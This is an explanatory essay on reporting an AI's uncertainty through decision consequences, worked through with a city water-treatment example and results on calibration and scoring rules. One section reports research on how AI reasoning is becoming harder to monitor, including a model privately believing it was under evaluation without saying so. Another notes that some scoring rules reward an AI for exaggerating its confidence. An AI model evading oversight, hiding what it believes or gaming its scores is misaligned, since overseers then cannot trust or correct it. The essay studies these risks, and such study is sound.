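# Reporting an AI's uncertainty through its consequences for human decisions

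## What an AI could report when people cannot understand its hypotheses

A consequence report is a way for an artificial intelligence (AI) to communicate uncertainty to people who have a decision to make. The familiar way is to name some hypotheses and give each a probability. For example, a doctor might put the chance of a sprain at 80% and of a fracture at 20%. A consequence report instead gives people the expected outcome of each option, an estimate of what they would gain by finding out more before they choose, or predictions that they can check later, without stating the hypotheses.

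Reporting consequences is a response to the worry that a very capable AI system might predict the world well using illegible hypotheses, meaning ones that people cannot state or grasp in their own concepts. A patient can use a report of "80% sprain", but nobody can use an 80% probability for a hypothesis they cannot understand, however good the evidence for it. Reporting consequences instead might remove the need to translate between the AI's concepts and human ones, but whether it does is an open question. The same translation problem may return when somebody has to settle which options to compare, which outcomes count and how much each is worth.

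### Basic terms

A credence is the probability that a person or an AI gives to a claim. Someone who is fairly sure they left their keys in a coat pocket may have a credence of 0.8 that the keys are there and 0.2 that they are somewhere else.

An agent can use its credences to choose between options by comparing their expected utilities. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a nuisance worth −1, getting soaked without one is worth −10, and walking dry with free hands is worth 0. At a 20% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −2 (a fifth of −10), so carrying it, at −1, is better. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophy textbook, models a rational agent using credences, utilities, and a rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The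 rule determines which act is best given the agent's beliefs and desires but doesn't restrict how the agent arrives at it, so a person who takes the umbrella out of habit also satisfies the rule.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. But a forecaster can be calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be rainy. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated.

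Coarse-graining means grouping many distinct possibilities under one description, which loses the differences between them. "Rain tomorrow" covers both a drizzle at dawn and a cloudburst at noon. Anything that reasons with limited memory has to do some of this. In the textbook's example, a robot with opinions about only 50 independent propositions would, without coarse-graining, need a separate credence for each of their 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion. Designers therefore store credences for whole sets of possibilities, or describe the robot's uncertainty about the distance to its charging station with a bell curve, which takes two numbers.

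An ontology mismatch is a difference between the basic categories in an AI's model of the world and those in a human's. People have milder mismatches with each other. A gardener sorts plants into flowers and weeds, while a botanist sorts them by descent. No botanical family corresponds to "weed", because a weed is any plant that the gardener does not want where it grows. A botanist who knows every species in a garden may still need to ask what the gardener wants before counting the weeds.

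### A city decides about its water

Suppose an AI is advising a city council on whether to adopt a new water treatment or keep the old one. The AI is honest and its credences are as good as the evidence allows, so any problem in the example comes from communication alone. It has four hypotheses about what the new treatment would do, none of which people can understand, and a score for how well the city would fare under each. The old treatment scores 0 under all four.

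| Hypothesis | The AI's credence | Score of the new treatment |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.4 | +10 |
| H2 | 0.3 | +10 |
| H3 | 0.2 | −5 |
| H4 | 0.1 | −40 |

The expected score of the new treatment is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−40) = 2.

If the AI reported only the first two columns, the council would learn nothing that bears on the vote. If the scores of H1 and H4 were swapped, the disaster would become the most likely case and the expected score would drop from 2 to −13, but the council would still see the same four names and probabilities. A probability is useful to people only if they know what it is a probability of. The council also couldn't rely on the AI's track record with such hypotheses, because none of its members could tell if H3 turned out to be true.

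A report of expected outcomes would give only two scores, +2 for the new treatment and 0 for the old one. The council can act on these, but no hypothesis leads to a score of +2, and the average hides a 10% chance of disaster. A fuller report would give the new treatment a 70% chance of +10, a 20% chance of −5 and a 10% chance of −40. This version still combines H1 and H2 into one line, which is a form of coarse-graining. That is harmless for this vote because both hypotheses lead to the same score, but it could matter next year if the city faces a choice for which H1 and H2 predict different outcomes.

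The AI could also report the value of information, which is how much the expected result of a choice improves if the council learns something before choosing. For example, it could report that knowing in advance whether the new treatment will help or harm is worth up to 5 points, because the city could then keep the old treatment in the harmful cases. A pilot study that costs the equivalent of 6 points is therefore not worth running, however much it would reveal. The council can use this figure without understanding H3 or H4, but it may have to trust the AI about which measurement would show whether the treatment will help or harm.

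Predictions, by contrast, concern events that people can see for themselves. Suppose that hospital admissions for stomach illness would fall under H1 and H2 and rise under H3 and H4. The AI could tell the council, "If the city adopts the new treatment, there is a 70% chance that admissions for stomach illness will be lower a year from now." The council can learn little from one such prediction about whether the AI is calibrated, because even a calibrated adviser's 70% predictions fail about three times in ten. Over a few hundred predictions, the council can compare the AI's percentages with what happened, which it could never do for the hypotheses. But the council must still work out on its own how much a fall in admissions is worth and how bad a rise would be.

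### Two answers to the translation problem

One can argue that these reports avoid translation because the council never sees the hypotheses. Four hypotheses go into the calculation, and one number per option comes out. The textbook has a similar example about values. If only 20 of the robot's 50 propositions matter to it, it needs utilities for about a million combinations instead of a quadrillion. By the same reasoning, a report needs only as many distinctions as the council has concerns, however rich the AI's own model is. Defenders can add that an event nobody understands does harm only if it has consequences that somebody understands.

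People already rely on some things they do not fully understand. *The Legibility Problem* (2026), an essay by the computational biologist Matthew Carter, gives two examples. Chess grandmasters study the evaluations of engines whose play they often cannot fully understand. Metformin, a diabetes drug, has millions of users and has been in use for more than 70 years, but researchers still cannot fully explain its mechanism. Doctors prescribe it because they know what it does for patients. The comparison is limited because, as Carter notes, metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials. Doctors have observed the drug's effects, whereas the council has only an AI's forecast of what would happen.

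The rival answer is that the reports move the translation into the decision frame, where it is harder to see. A decision frame is the list of options, the outcomes that count and the values put on them. The rules of chess provide this frame by fixing the legal moves and what counts as a win. Carter observes that a stronger engine cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a stronger scientific intelligence could change the concepts people use to describe the world. No rulebook provides the frame for decisions about the water supply, so somebody has to write it.

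To give H4 its score of −40, the AI must first translate something no council member can picture into amounts of illness, expense, or whatever else the score covers, as in the example of the botanist counting weeds. The council cannot inspect this translation because it happens inside the AI. If H4 involves a lasting change in people's bodies that fits no diagnosis, a score built from diagnosed illness and cost would count that change as 0. The expected score would then rise from 2 to 6, and the council would adopt the treatment more confidently, seeing nothing wrong in the report. The list of options has the same weakness, since a trial in one district cannot come out best if nobody lists it. This objection is closely related to what decision theorists call the small-worlds problem, the question of whether the best choice in a simplified description of the world stays best in a fuller one.

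Much then depends on where ontology mismatches occur. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website about artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across the board), argues that an advanced system is unlikely to replace concepts of everyday things such as trees, people and food. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than by the features people use. The essay considers theoretical concepts more open to replacement. Physics has repeatedly discarded its basic concepts since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. The essay expects a system beyond human level to keep inventing new physics and mathematics, as well as new specialised concepts of the kind people make up for a purpose, like the pawn in chess, which nobody would think of without the game.

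This argument has no experimental support, but if it is roughly right, it favours some reports of consequences over others. The AI's hypotheses about water chemistry would be theoretical and might well use concepts that people lack. People and the AI would share, or nearly share, the concept of a hospital admission. A score for "how well the city fares" seems different, because people construct it for a purpose and an AI need not have the same concept. Predictions of events such as hospital admissions would then be safer to report than expected scores.

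### How readable AI reasoning is in late 2026

None of this would be pressing if AI systems did all their reasoning in plain words. For a while the leading language models seemed close to doing so. They write out a chain of thought, a running text of intermediate steps, before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to check that text for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests models before release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

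One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Further progress will probably widen the gap. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), found that the better a base model predicts text, the better it reasons without a written chain of thought.

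If a model's written reasoning covers less of its computation, the alternative is to examine its internal activity. Language models hold their intermediate results as activations, which are long lists of numbers that a reader cannot interpret. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break these down into understandable parts and to explain completely how the parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift away from that goal. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but the team is having more success describing internal activity in words. Anthropic has built working monitors this way, though the team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

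The doubt about reliability comes from how the tools work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training rewards good reconstructions but does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful, or even readable. The descriptions still became more informative during training, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. However, a successful reconstruction guarantees only that the second copy can use the words, and a human reader may interpret them differently.

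Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, took an approach closer to a consequence report. Feng's system writes example texts that should strongly activate an internal direction, a pattern of activation that may stand for a concept, but it doesn't explain the direction. Anyone with access to the model can check the examples by running them through it. The examples activated 89% of a held-out set of features that another interpretability method had picked out. Readers must guess what the examples have in common, and they might fail if the concept is truly alien.

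The evidence from AISI and OpenAI does not show that models have hypotheses that people cannot understand. A model that skips the written working may still be using ordinary concepts, just as a student who does a sum mentally uses the same numbers as one who writes it down. Some evidence suggests that models often do use ordinary concepts. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, the result is that multi-step reasoning runs through a small workspace of concepts that the model can put into words, separate from its more automatic processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that recovers the unstated intermediate steps more reliably, though they ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

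However, the lens is poorly suited to the council's problem because its readout consists of words and word fragments from the model's vocabulary. A concept that has no word would appear as a scatter of loosely related words or as noise, and a researcher could easily discard it as a bad reading.

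## Mathematical results on when expected outcomes are enough to decide well

In the water example, the council can choose well from two numbers, +2 for the new treatment and 0 for the old one, without knowing what any hypothesis means. The reason lies in the formula for expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(h) × u(a, h)

Here a is an option, the sum runs over the hypotheses h, p(h) is the AI's credence in h, and u(a, h) is the option's score if h is true. The hypotheses only match each credence with a score, so every term would stay the same if the AI renamed H3 or described it in a language no human could learn. Once the council has settled the options and scores, the option with the highest sum is best for anyone who accepts those scores and wants the best average result.

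*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves a similar result for an agent that makes an observation before it acts. If the agent cares only about the average outcome, it needs only the probabilities that the observation implies, and it uses those only to compute one number per action.

The council still learns more from the two scores than it would from a bare recommendation. Suppose a member knows that the building works will leave the city 3 points worse off, a loss the AI's scores don't include. If that loss is the same under every hypothesis, the member can subtract 3 from +2 and vote for the old treatment.

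### Grouping possibilities without changing the answer

The AI can also merge hypotheses before it reports, provided that it does so correctly. A partition divides all the possibilities into groups that do not overlap and leave nothing out. A decision rule has partition invariance if it gives an option the same value whichever partition people use. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, considers this property indispensable and credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with a theory that has it. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of an option A is

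U(A) = Σ p(E | A) × U(A and E)

where the sum runs over the groups E of any partition, and p(E | A) is the probability of a group given that the agent takes option A.

The proof takes two steps. First, define the utility of a group as the average utility of its members, weighted by their probabilities within the group:

U(A and E) = Σ p(h | A and E) × u(A, h)

Multiplying by the probability of the group then gives each member the weight it had before grouping, because p(E | A) × p(h | A and E) = p(h | A). Adding the groups therefore gives the original sum over single hypotheses. In the water example, three ways of grouping give the same result.

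| Grouping | Probability and score of each group | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 at +10, 0.3 at +10, 0.2 at −5, 0.1 at −40 | 2 |
| H1 with H2, H3 with H4 | 0.7 at +10, 0.3 at −16.7 | 2 |
| H1 with H3, H2 with H4 | 0.6 at +5, 0.4 at −2.5 | 2 |

The score of −16.7 for H3 with H4 is (0.2 × −5 + 0.1 × −40) / 0.3. Other ways of summarising the group would give the wrong answer. If the AI gave the group the score of its worst member, −40, the expected score of the new treatment would be −5 and the council would reject it. If the AI used the score of the more likely member, −5, the expected score would be 5.5.

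The weights have to come from credences. If the council saw only the four scores and treated the hypotheses as equally likely, the new treatment would average −6.25. But if the AI had listed H1 as four separate variants, the average over seven hypotheses would be about +0.7, and the council would adopt the treatment because of how the AI had written the list.

Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, describes a related condition on preferences. If someone prefers A to B, and A and B cannot both be true, then "A or B" must rank between them. The council can check an AI's scores against this condition. If the AI scored the new treatment +2 overall but −1 in the helpful cases and −16.7 in the harmful ones, the council would know something was wrong without understanding any of the cases.

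Joyce points out that some versions of expected utility theory lack partition invariance. The statistician L. J. Savage's version gives each state of the world a single probability that doesn't depend on which option the agent takes. This is guaranteed to work only if the agent describes outcomes in enough detail to settle everything it cares about, and that requirement creates the small-worlds problem. Suppose the council groups possibilities by whether the city's pipes corrode, and the new treatment makes corrosion more likely. Using the same probability of corrosion for both options would make the new treatment look too good or the old one too bad. Jeffrey's formula avoids this by using the probability of corrosion given each option.

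Decision theorists disagree about what "given" should mean here. If cities with bad water tend to adopt new treatments, adoption is evidence of illness even when the treatment causes none. Causal decision theorists therefore use the probability that illness would follow if the city were to adopt the treatment. Joyce shows that their theory can also be partition invariant, as long as it uses this kind of probability both between groups and within them. The AI can therefore group hypotheses under either reading of "given", but it should not mix the two.

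Even with partition invariance, a person or the AI still has to score each hypothesis in a group. The harmful group's score of −16.7 depends on scores of −5 for H3 and −40 for H4. If H4 deserved −60, the group's score would be −23.3 and the new treatment's expected score would drop from 2 to 0. A mistake about one illegible hypothesis could thus eliminate the new treatment's whole advantage, and regrouping the hypotheses would not reveal the mistake.

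Nor can the council work backwards from an AI's preferences to its credences. Suppose the city has adopted the new treatment, and set the zero of the scale at the expected score of 2. The four hypotheses now score +8, +8, −7 and −42. A theorem of Bolker's, which Joyce discusses, implies that another AI could rank every piece of news about these hypotheses in the same order while holding different credences and values:

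| Hypothesis | First AI: credence and score | Second AI: credence and score |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.400 at +8 | 0.432 at +7.5 |
| H2 | 0.300 at +8 | 0.324 at +7.5 |
| H3 | 0.200 at −7 | 0.186 at −7.6 |
| H4 | 0.100 at −42 | 0.058 at −73 |

The second AI considers the disaster about half as likely as the first AI does, and much worse. Someone who saw only their rankings could not tell the two AIs apart. This happens whenever there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be. Joyce's solution is to use comparisons of confidence as evidence alongside preferences. The council could do this by asking each AI for its probability that the treatment will do harm, which is 30% for the first and about 24% for the second.

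### People who weigh bad outcomes differently

Everyone so far has accepted the same scores, but suppose one council member counts every loss double. For this member, H3 is worth −10 and H4 is worth −80, so the expected score of the new treatment is 7 − 2 − 8 = −3, and the old treatment is better. The member cannot work this out from the reported average of 2, because a treatment certain to score +2 would have the same average, and the member would accept it.

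The AI can solve this problem by reporting two numbers instead of one, an expected gain of 7 and an expected loss of 5. Anyone who multiplies losses by a constant can then compare the two. The new treatment is better for people who multiply losses by less than 1.4 and worse for people who multiply them by more. But the AI must not average gains and losses together. If it grouped H1 with H3 and H2 with H4, the member would see a gain of 5 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 2.5 with probability 0.4. A member who doubled that loss would get +1 instead of −3 and vote the wrong way. Partition invariance still holds, because grouping doesn't change the expected value of the member's own scores, but the member has to double the losses before the AI groups them.

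Other people may care about the score they can count on. Simeone considers an agent that picks the option with the highest value-at-risk, meaning the highest score that the option will reach or exceed with a chosen probability. The new treatment's value-at-risk is −5 at 90%, so a cautious council would keep the old one, but it is +10 at 70%, so a bolder council would switch. Simeone proves that reporting a well-chosen set of possibilities, with a rule to prepare for the worst case in it, can serve such an agent perfectly. For the new treatment at 90%, the set is H1, H2 and H3, and the council would need to know only that the worst score in it is −5. That score would be the same even if H4 scored −4,000, so Simeone suggests also looking at the average over the worst cases. For the new treatment, the average over the worst tenth is −40.

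Some theories of caution make grouping itself unreliable. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows people to give less weight to chances of doing better, without changing how much they value each outcome. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, explain the calculation. Order the outcomes from worst to best, start with the worst score, and add each improvement multiplied by a weight:

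REU = u₁ + Σ r(probability of doing at least as well as uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². For that person, the new water treatment is worth −40 + 0.9² × 35 + 0.7² × 15 = −4.3.

Suppose the AI first merges H3 and H4. By the same rule, the harmful group has a value of about −24.4, and the treatment as a whole has a value of about −7.6. Thoma and Weisberg give a simpler case. A gamble pays 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and its risk-weighted value is 5/9. Replacing the two lower outcomes with their own risk-weighted value of 1/4 reduces the value of the gamble to 4/9. Someone who could have 1/2 for certain would take the original gamble but refuse the merged one.

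Buchak replies that people should apply the theory only to final outcomes, whose value does not depend on anything further. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this creates a problem for the theory's best-known success, which is explaining a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination of preferences, but Buchak's theory allows it because the first choice includes a certain prize. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the certain $1 million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.9901.

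But a person with $1 million still faces chance events such as illness and lawsuits. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve of how well life might go, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the utility of the first million. The "certain" million is now worth 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so the theory now favors the gamble and no longer explains what most people choose. A much narrower bell curve and a slightly more cautious person restore the original pattern, but Thoma and Weisberg find it implausible that people are so sure how their lives will go. They searched numerically over a few kinds of model, so a defender of the theory may still find a better one.

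An AI could still advise a client who weights risk in this way, but it would have to obtain the client's risk function and apply it to its most detailed hypotheses before grouping them. People are least able to check those hypotheses. Thoma and Weisberg offer some support for simple averages by citing Buchak's own observation that, under plausible assumptions, cautious people and ordinary maximisers choose almost alike when they consider everything that could happen in their lives. An average calculated from coarse groups may then approximate the cautious person's choice better than a risk-weighted value calculated from the same groups. This argument is weak if a single decision, such as a vote about the water supply, carries most of the risk.

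### What finding out more is worth

Expected outcomes can also tell the council whether to investigate before it votes. Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard developed the theory of the value of information in the 1960s. As a formula, the value of a test is

VOI = Σ p(o) × max EU(a | o) − max EU(a)

Here o is a possible result of the test, each maximum is over the options, and the last term is the expected score of choosing now. If the council votes now, it adopts the new treatment and expects a score of 2. If it first learned which hypothesis was true, it would adopt the new treatment under H1 and H2 and keep the old one under H3 and H4. Its expected score would then be 0.7 × 10 = 7, so this knowledge is worth 7 − 2 = 5.

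A test that showed only whether H4 was true would be almost as useful. In the 10% of cases where H4 is true, the council would keep the old treatment and score 0. In the other cases it would adopt the new one, contributing 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 to the expected score. The test is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4.

Another test separates H1 and H3 from H2 and H4. For H1 and H3, the new treatment contributes 4 − 1 = 3, so the council would adopt it. For H2 and H4, it would contribute 3 − 4 = −1, so the council would keep the old treatment and get 0. The council would get 2 without the test, so the test is worth 3 − 2 = 1. The table also shows each test's value to the member who counts losses double and would keep the old treatment without a test.

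| What the test separates | Value to the council | Value to the member who doubles losses |
|---|---|---|
| All four hypotheses | 5 | 7 |
| H1 and H2 from H3 and H4 | 5 | 7 |
| H4 from the rest | 4 | 5 |
| H1 and H3 from H2 and H4 | 1 | 2 |
| H1 and H4 from H2 and H3 | 0 | 1 |

The last test is worth nothing to the council, although it would teach the AI a lot. Its two results are equally likely, so it provides one bit of information, the most that any yes-or-no test can provide. But one result leaves the new treatment ahead and the other produces a tie, so the council never has a reason to change its vote. The test for H4 provides less than half a bit but is worth 4 points. An AI that chose experiments by how much it would learn from them could therefore waste a lot of the city's money.

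Suppose the test for H4 takes away 1 point and shows a red or a blue light. The AI can tell the council that the test is worth 4 points, that red has a 10% probability, and that the city should keep the old treatment on red and adopt the new one on blue. The council can weigh the 4 points against the 1 point and follow the instruction without knowing what H4 is.

A realistic test makes mistakes. If it shows red in 80% of cases where H4 is true and in 10% of cases where any other hypothesis is true, its value drops from 4 to 2.6. The council has to trust the AI about these error rates and may struggle to check them, because it cannot tell afterwards whether H4 was true. The values also depend on the scores, as the two columns show. Mathematics cannot establish whether language models choose experiments well, so this has to be measured empirically.

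### Reports made for one user and read by another

Other organizations besides the council will want to use the AI's knowledge. Suppose a hospital must decide whether to buy special filters for its dialysis machines. If the city adopts the new treatment, the hospital will need the filters under H2 and H4 but not under H1 and H3. The filters cost 2 points, and the hospital loses 10 points if it needs them and doesn't have them. With a 40% chance of needing them, the hospital should buy them.

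The test that separates H1 and H3 from H2 and H4 would show the hospital whether it needs the filters. The hospital would then buy them only 40% of the time, saving 1.2 points on average. The test that separates helpful from harmful cases would be useless to the hospital, which would buy the filters after either result. The probability of needing them would be about 43% after a helpful result and 33% after a harmful one, and they are worth buying above 20%. The council would prefer the helpful-or-harmful test, which is worth 5 points to it, compared with only 1 for the other test.

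The statistician David Blackwell studied such comparisons in the early 1950s. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes the ordering named after him, in which one source of calibrated predictions ranks above another if it is at least as useful in every decision problem. A report on all four hypotheses ranks above any report that merges some of them, because a reader of the fuller report can always merge them. But many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, including the hospital's favourite test and the council's.

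This means that an AI writing a consequence report can safely discard a distinction only if it knows who will use the report. A score of +2 is enough for the council's vote, but the hospital cannot tell from that score that it has a 40% chance of needing filters. The AI could write separate reports for the hospital and the water company, as long as somebody told it about their decisions. A single report for all possible users would have to preserve every distinction that could matter to any of them, and nobody could read such a report if the AI's hypotheses were illegible.

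### Checking an adviser by the losses it predicts

These results assume that the AI's credences are as good as the evidence allows, and people who use a real adviser need some way to check that. Ordinary calibration is hard to check when there are many possible outcomes, because an auditor has to group together the cases where the AI gave the same full list of probabilities, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

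Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced a less demanding standard, decision calibration. The only errors that count are those that matter to some decision maker in a chosen group. They describe decision makers by loss functions, which are utilities with the sign reversed. A forecaster is decision calibrated for a set L of loss functions if

E( ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂)) ) = E( ℓ(Y, δ(p̂)) )

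for every loss function ℓ in L, and for every decision rule δ that chooses from the same actions and would be best for some loss function in L. Here p̂ is the forecast in a particular case, δ(p̂) is the action that somebody takes on seeing it, Ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from the forecast, and Y is what actually happens. Both sides are averages over many cases. The left side is the loss that the forecasts lead people to expect, and the right side is the loss they suffer.

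Decision calibration guarantees that the user's average loss will match the predicted one, and that the user could not have done better by acting on the forecasts as though they had another loss function in L. If L contains every possible loss function, decision calibration is as demanding as full calibration. But Zhao and colleagues show that if L contains only loss functions for decisions with a fixed number of actions, the data an auditor needs grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes.

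They also prove a result close to what a defender of consequence reports would want. If a forecaster meets this standard for all decisions with K actions, then for any one of those decisions, we can replace the forecasts with a simplified version that uses at most K different forecasts, recommends the same action in every case, and is fully calibrated. For a choice between two water treatments, two different forecasts are enough, however many hypotheses are involved.

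Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories. In one example, a hospital used the network's probabilities to decide whether to treat, and its losses were generally much greater than they had led it to expect. After recalibration, its expected and actual losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, the method narrowed the gap between expected and actual losses but reduced the losses themselves only slightly, so the hospital mainly benefited from knowing what losses to expect.

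The result depends on the choice of L. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) illustrates this with a Wisconsin system that predicts whether pupils will finish high school on time. Officials use the predictions to sort pupils into high, medium and low risk. Several loss functions would justify the same sorting, and the predictions may estimate the officials' losses correctly under one but not another. Likewise, an AI that is decision calibrated for the council's scores may give wrong estimates for the member who counts losses double, unless L includes that member's scores too.

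The guarantees also hold only on average. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital cannot use them to promise an individual patient a low expected loss. Similarly, a council that votes on its water once in a generation has no such guarantee for that vote, and has to rely on the AI's record with other cities or other decisions.

The check would also be harder for the council than for the hospital. Once doctors know what a skin lesion was, they know how well both treating it and leaving it alone would have turned out. The council would see the result of only the treatment it chose. It could compare the predicted score with the actual one without ever knowing which hypothesis was true, but it couldn't directly see whether the other treatment would have been better.

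A rough calculation shows how many cases such advice might need. Suppose the AI took its four credences from the frequencies of H1 to H4 in a sample of similar cities. Simeone gives a formula for how far such frequencies may be from the true probabilities. With 1,000 cities and 95% confidence, up to 5.4 percentage points of probability might belong to a different hypothesis. If they belonged to H4 instead of H1, the new treatment's expected score would drop from 2 to about −0.7. The AI would need about 1,800 cities to guarantee with 95% confidence that the new treatment was better on average. If it merged H1 and H2, which have the same score, it would need about 1,600, so grouping hypotheses can reduce the evidence needed as well as shorten the advice.

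### How much a miscalibrated forecast can cost

Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much the errors matter. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average distance between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, show that it can be misleading. In their example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second, so the calibration error is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would never change what they do.

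Other people could be worse off because of the bad forecasts. Suppose someone assigns a loss of 0.3 to carrying an umbrella and a loss of 1 to getting wet. They should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, so they carry it on days with a 40% forecast. The real chance of rain on those days is only 20%, so leaving it at home would give an average loss of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The bad forecasts therefore add 0.1 to this person's average loss on half of all days, or 0.05 overall.

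Hu and Wu's measure, calibration decision loss, is the largest such cost for any user. For one decision, take the best average payoff anybody could get by learning what the forecasts really mean, and subtract the payoff from taking them at face value:

loss for one decision = max E( u(σ(p), y) ) − E( u(a*(p), y) )

The maximum is over every rule σ for turning forecasts into actions, a*(p) is the action that would be best if the forecast p were correct, and y is the actual outcome. The calibration decision loss is the largest value of this difference over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that it is zero exactly when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Such a forecaster is safe to trust for any decision about the event, though its forecasts may give no information beyond the long-run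 average.

The loss is always between the square of the calibration error and twice the error, and it can come close to either limit. Consider two forecasters, each with an error of 0.05. The first always gives a 50% chance of rain in a town where it rains on 55% of days. Someone who has to guess the weather and breaks the tie by guessing "dry" will be right 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 0.1. The second gives forecasts spread evenly over almost the whole range from 0% to 100%, each 5 percentage points too high. No user loses much more than 0.0025, because few of the forecasts are close enough to any one person's threshold for the error to change their decision.

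Hu and Wu used this difference to design a method for forecasting events one at a time. Its calibration decision loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the forecaster look bad. No method can reduce ordinary calibration error that quickly in the same setting.

Auditing an existing forecaster is harder. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) points out that no finite number of cases is enough to estimate the full calibration decision loss in general. For example, an AI might give a slightly different probability every time, such as 41.37% and then 41.38%. Each number may occur only once, so nobody can tell how often events with exactly that forecast happen.

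Their solution is to limit the corrections that the auditor considers. The auditor can estimate the loss efficiently if corrections must preserve the order of the forecasts, so that a higher forecast never ends up below one that started lower. This also works for corrections that reverse the order a limited number of times, in a sense they define precisely. Requiring only that corrections change smoothly does not help, although smoothness makes some other measures of calibration practical. They also show that a long-established method for finding order-preserving corrections gives a single set of corrected forecasts that does about as well for every user as the best order-preserving correction for that user. This helps an AI with many clients, but the audit may miss errors that only a more complicated correction would fix.

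Calibration decision loss compares a forecaster only with a corrected version of itself. Feng and colleagues extend the comparison to any two forecasters. Their informativeness gap is the most that one forecaster can improve on the other's payoff in any decision, once payoffs from all decisions are put on a common scale. Blackwell's ordering shows only whether one calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another for every decision-maker. The gap also measures how much better it can be, and it applies to forecasters who are not calibrated. An auditor can estimate the gap from a record of forecasts and outcomes, without knowing how either forecaster works.

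In one of their examples, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50% and is perfectly calibrated. Another says 100% on 99% of rainy days and 0% on 99% of dry days. On the remaining days, it says 49% when the real chance is 51%, or 51% when the real chance is 49%. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but at least as useful as the first for every decision.

The choice is less clear between the second forecaster and a third, who says 99% on every rainy day and 1% on every dry day. Someone who cancels an event when rain is more likely than not would do best with the third, who is always on the correct side of 50%. Someone who cancels only when the chance of rain is above 99.5% would get no use from the third, who never goes above 99%, and should listen to the second. A city choosing between two AI advisers could face the same problem, and would need to know how certain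 its officials want to be before they act.

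## Mathematical results on predicting checkable events and the probability of harm

A council that keeps or drops its advisers according to their records has to score their forecasts, and so do developers who train an AI to predict. A poorly chosen scoring rule can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose an AI is 70% confident that hospital admissions for stomach illness will fall, and its score is the probability it reported for the actual outcome. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it reports 70%, but 0.7 if it reports 100%, so it can expect a higher score by exaggerating its confidence.

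A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect a higher score by reporting something other than its credences, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give two standard examples. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The quadratic rule pays

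S = 2p(o) − Σ p(i)²

where o is the actual outcome and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The table shows what it pays an AI whose credence is 70%.

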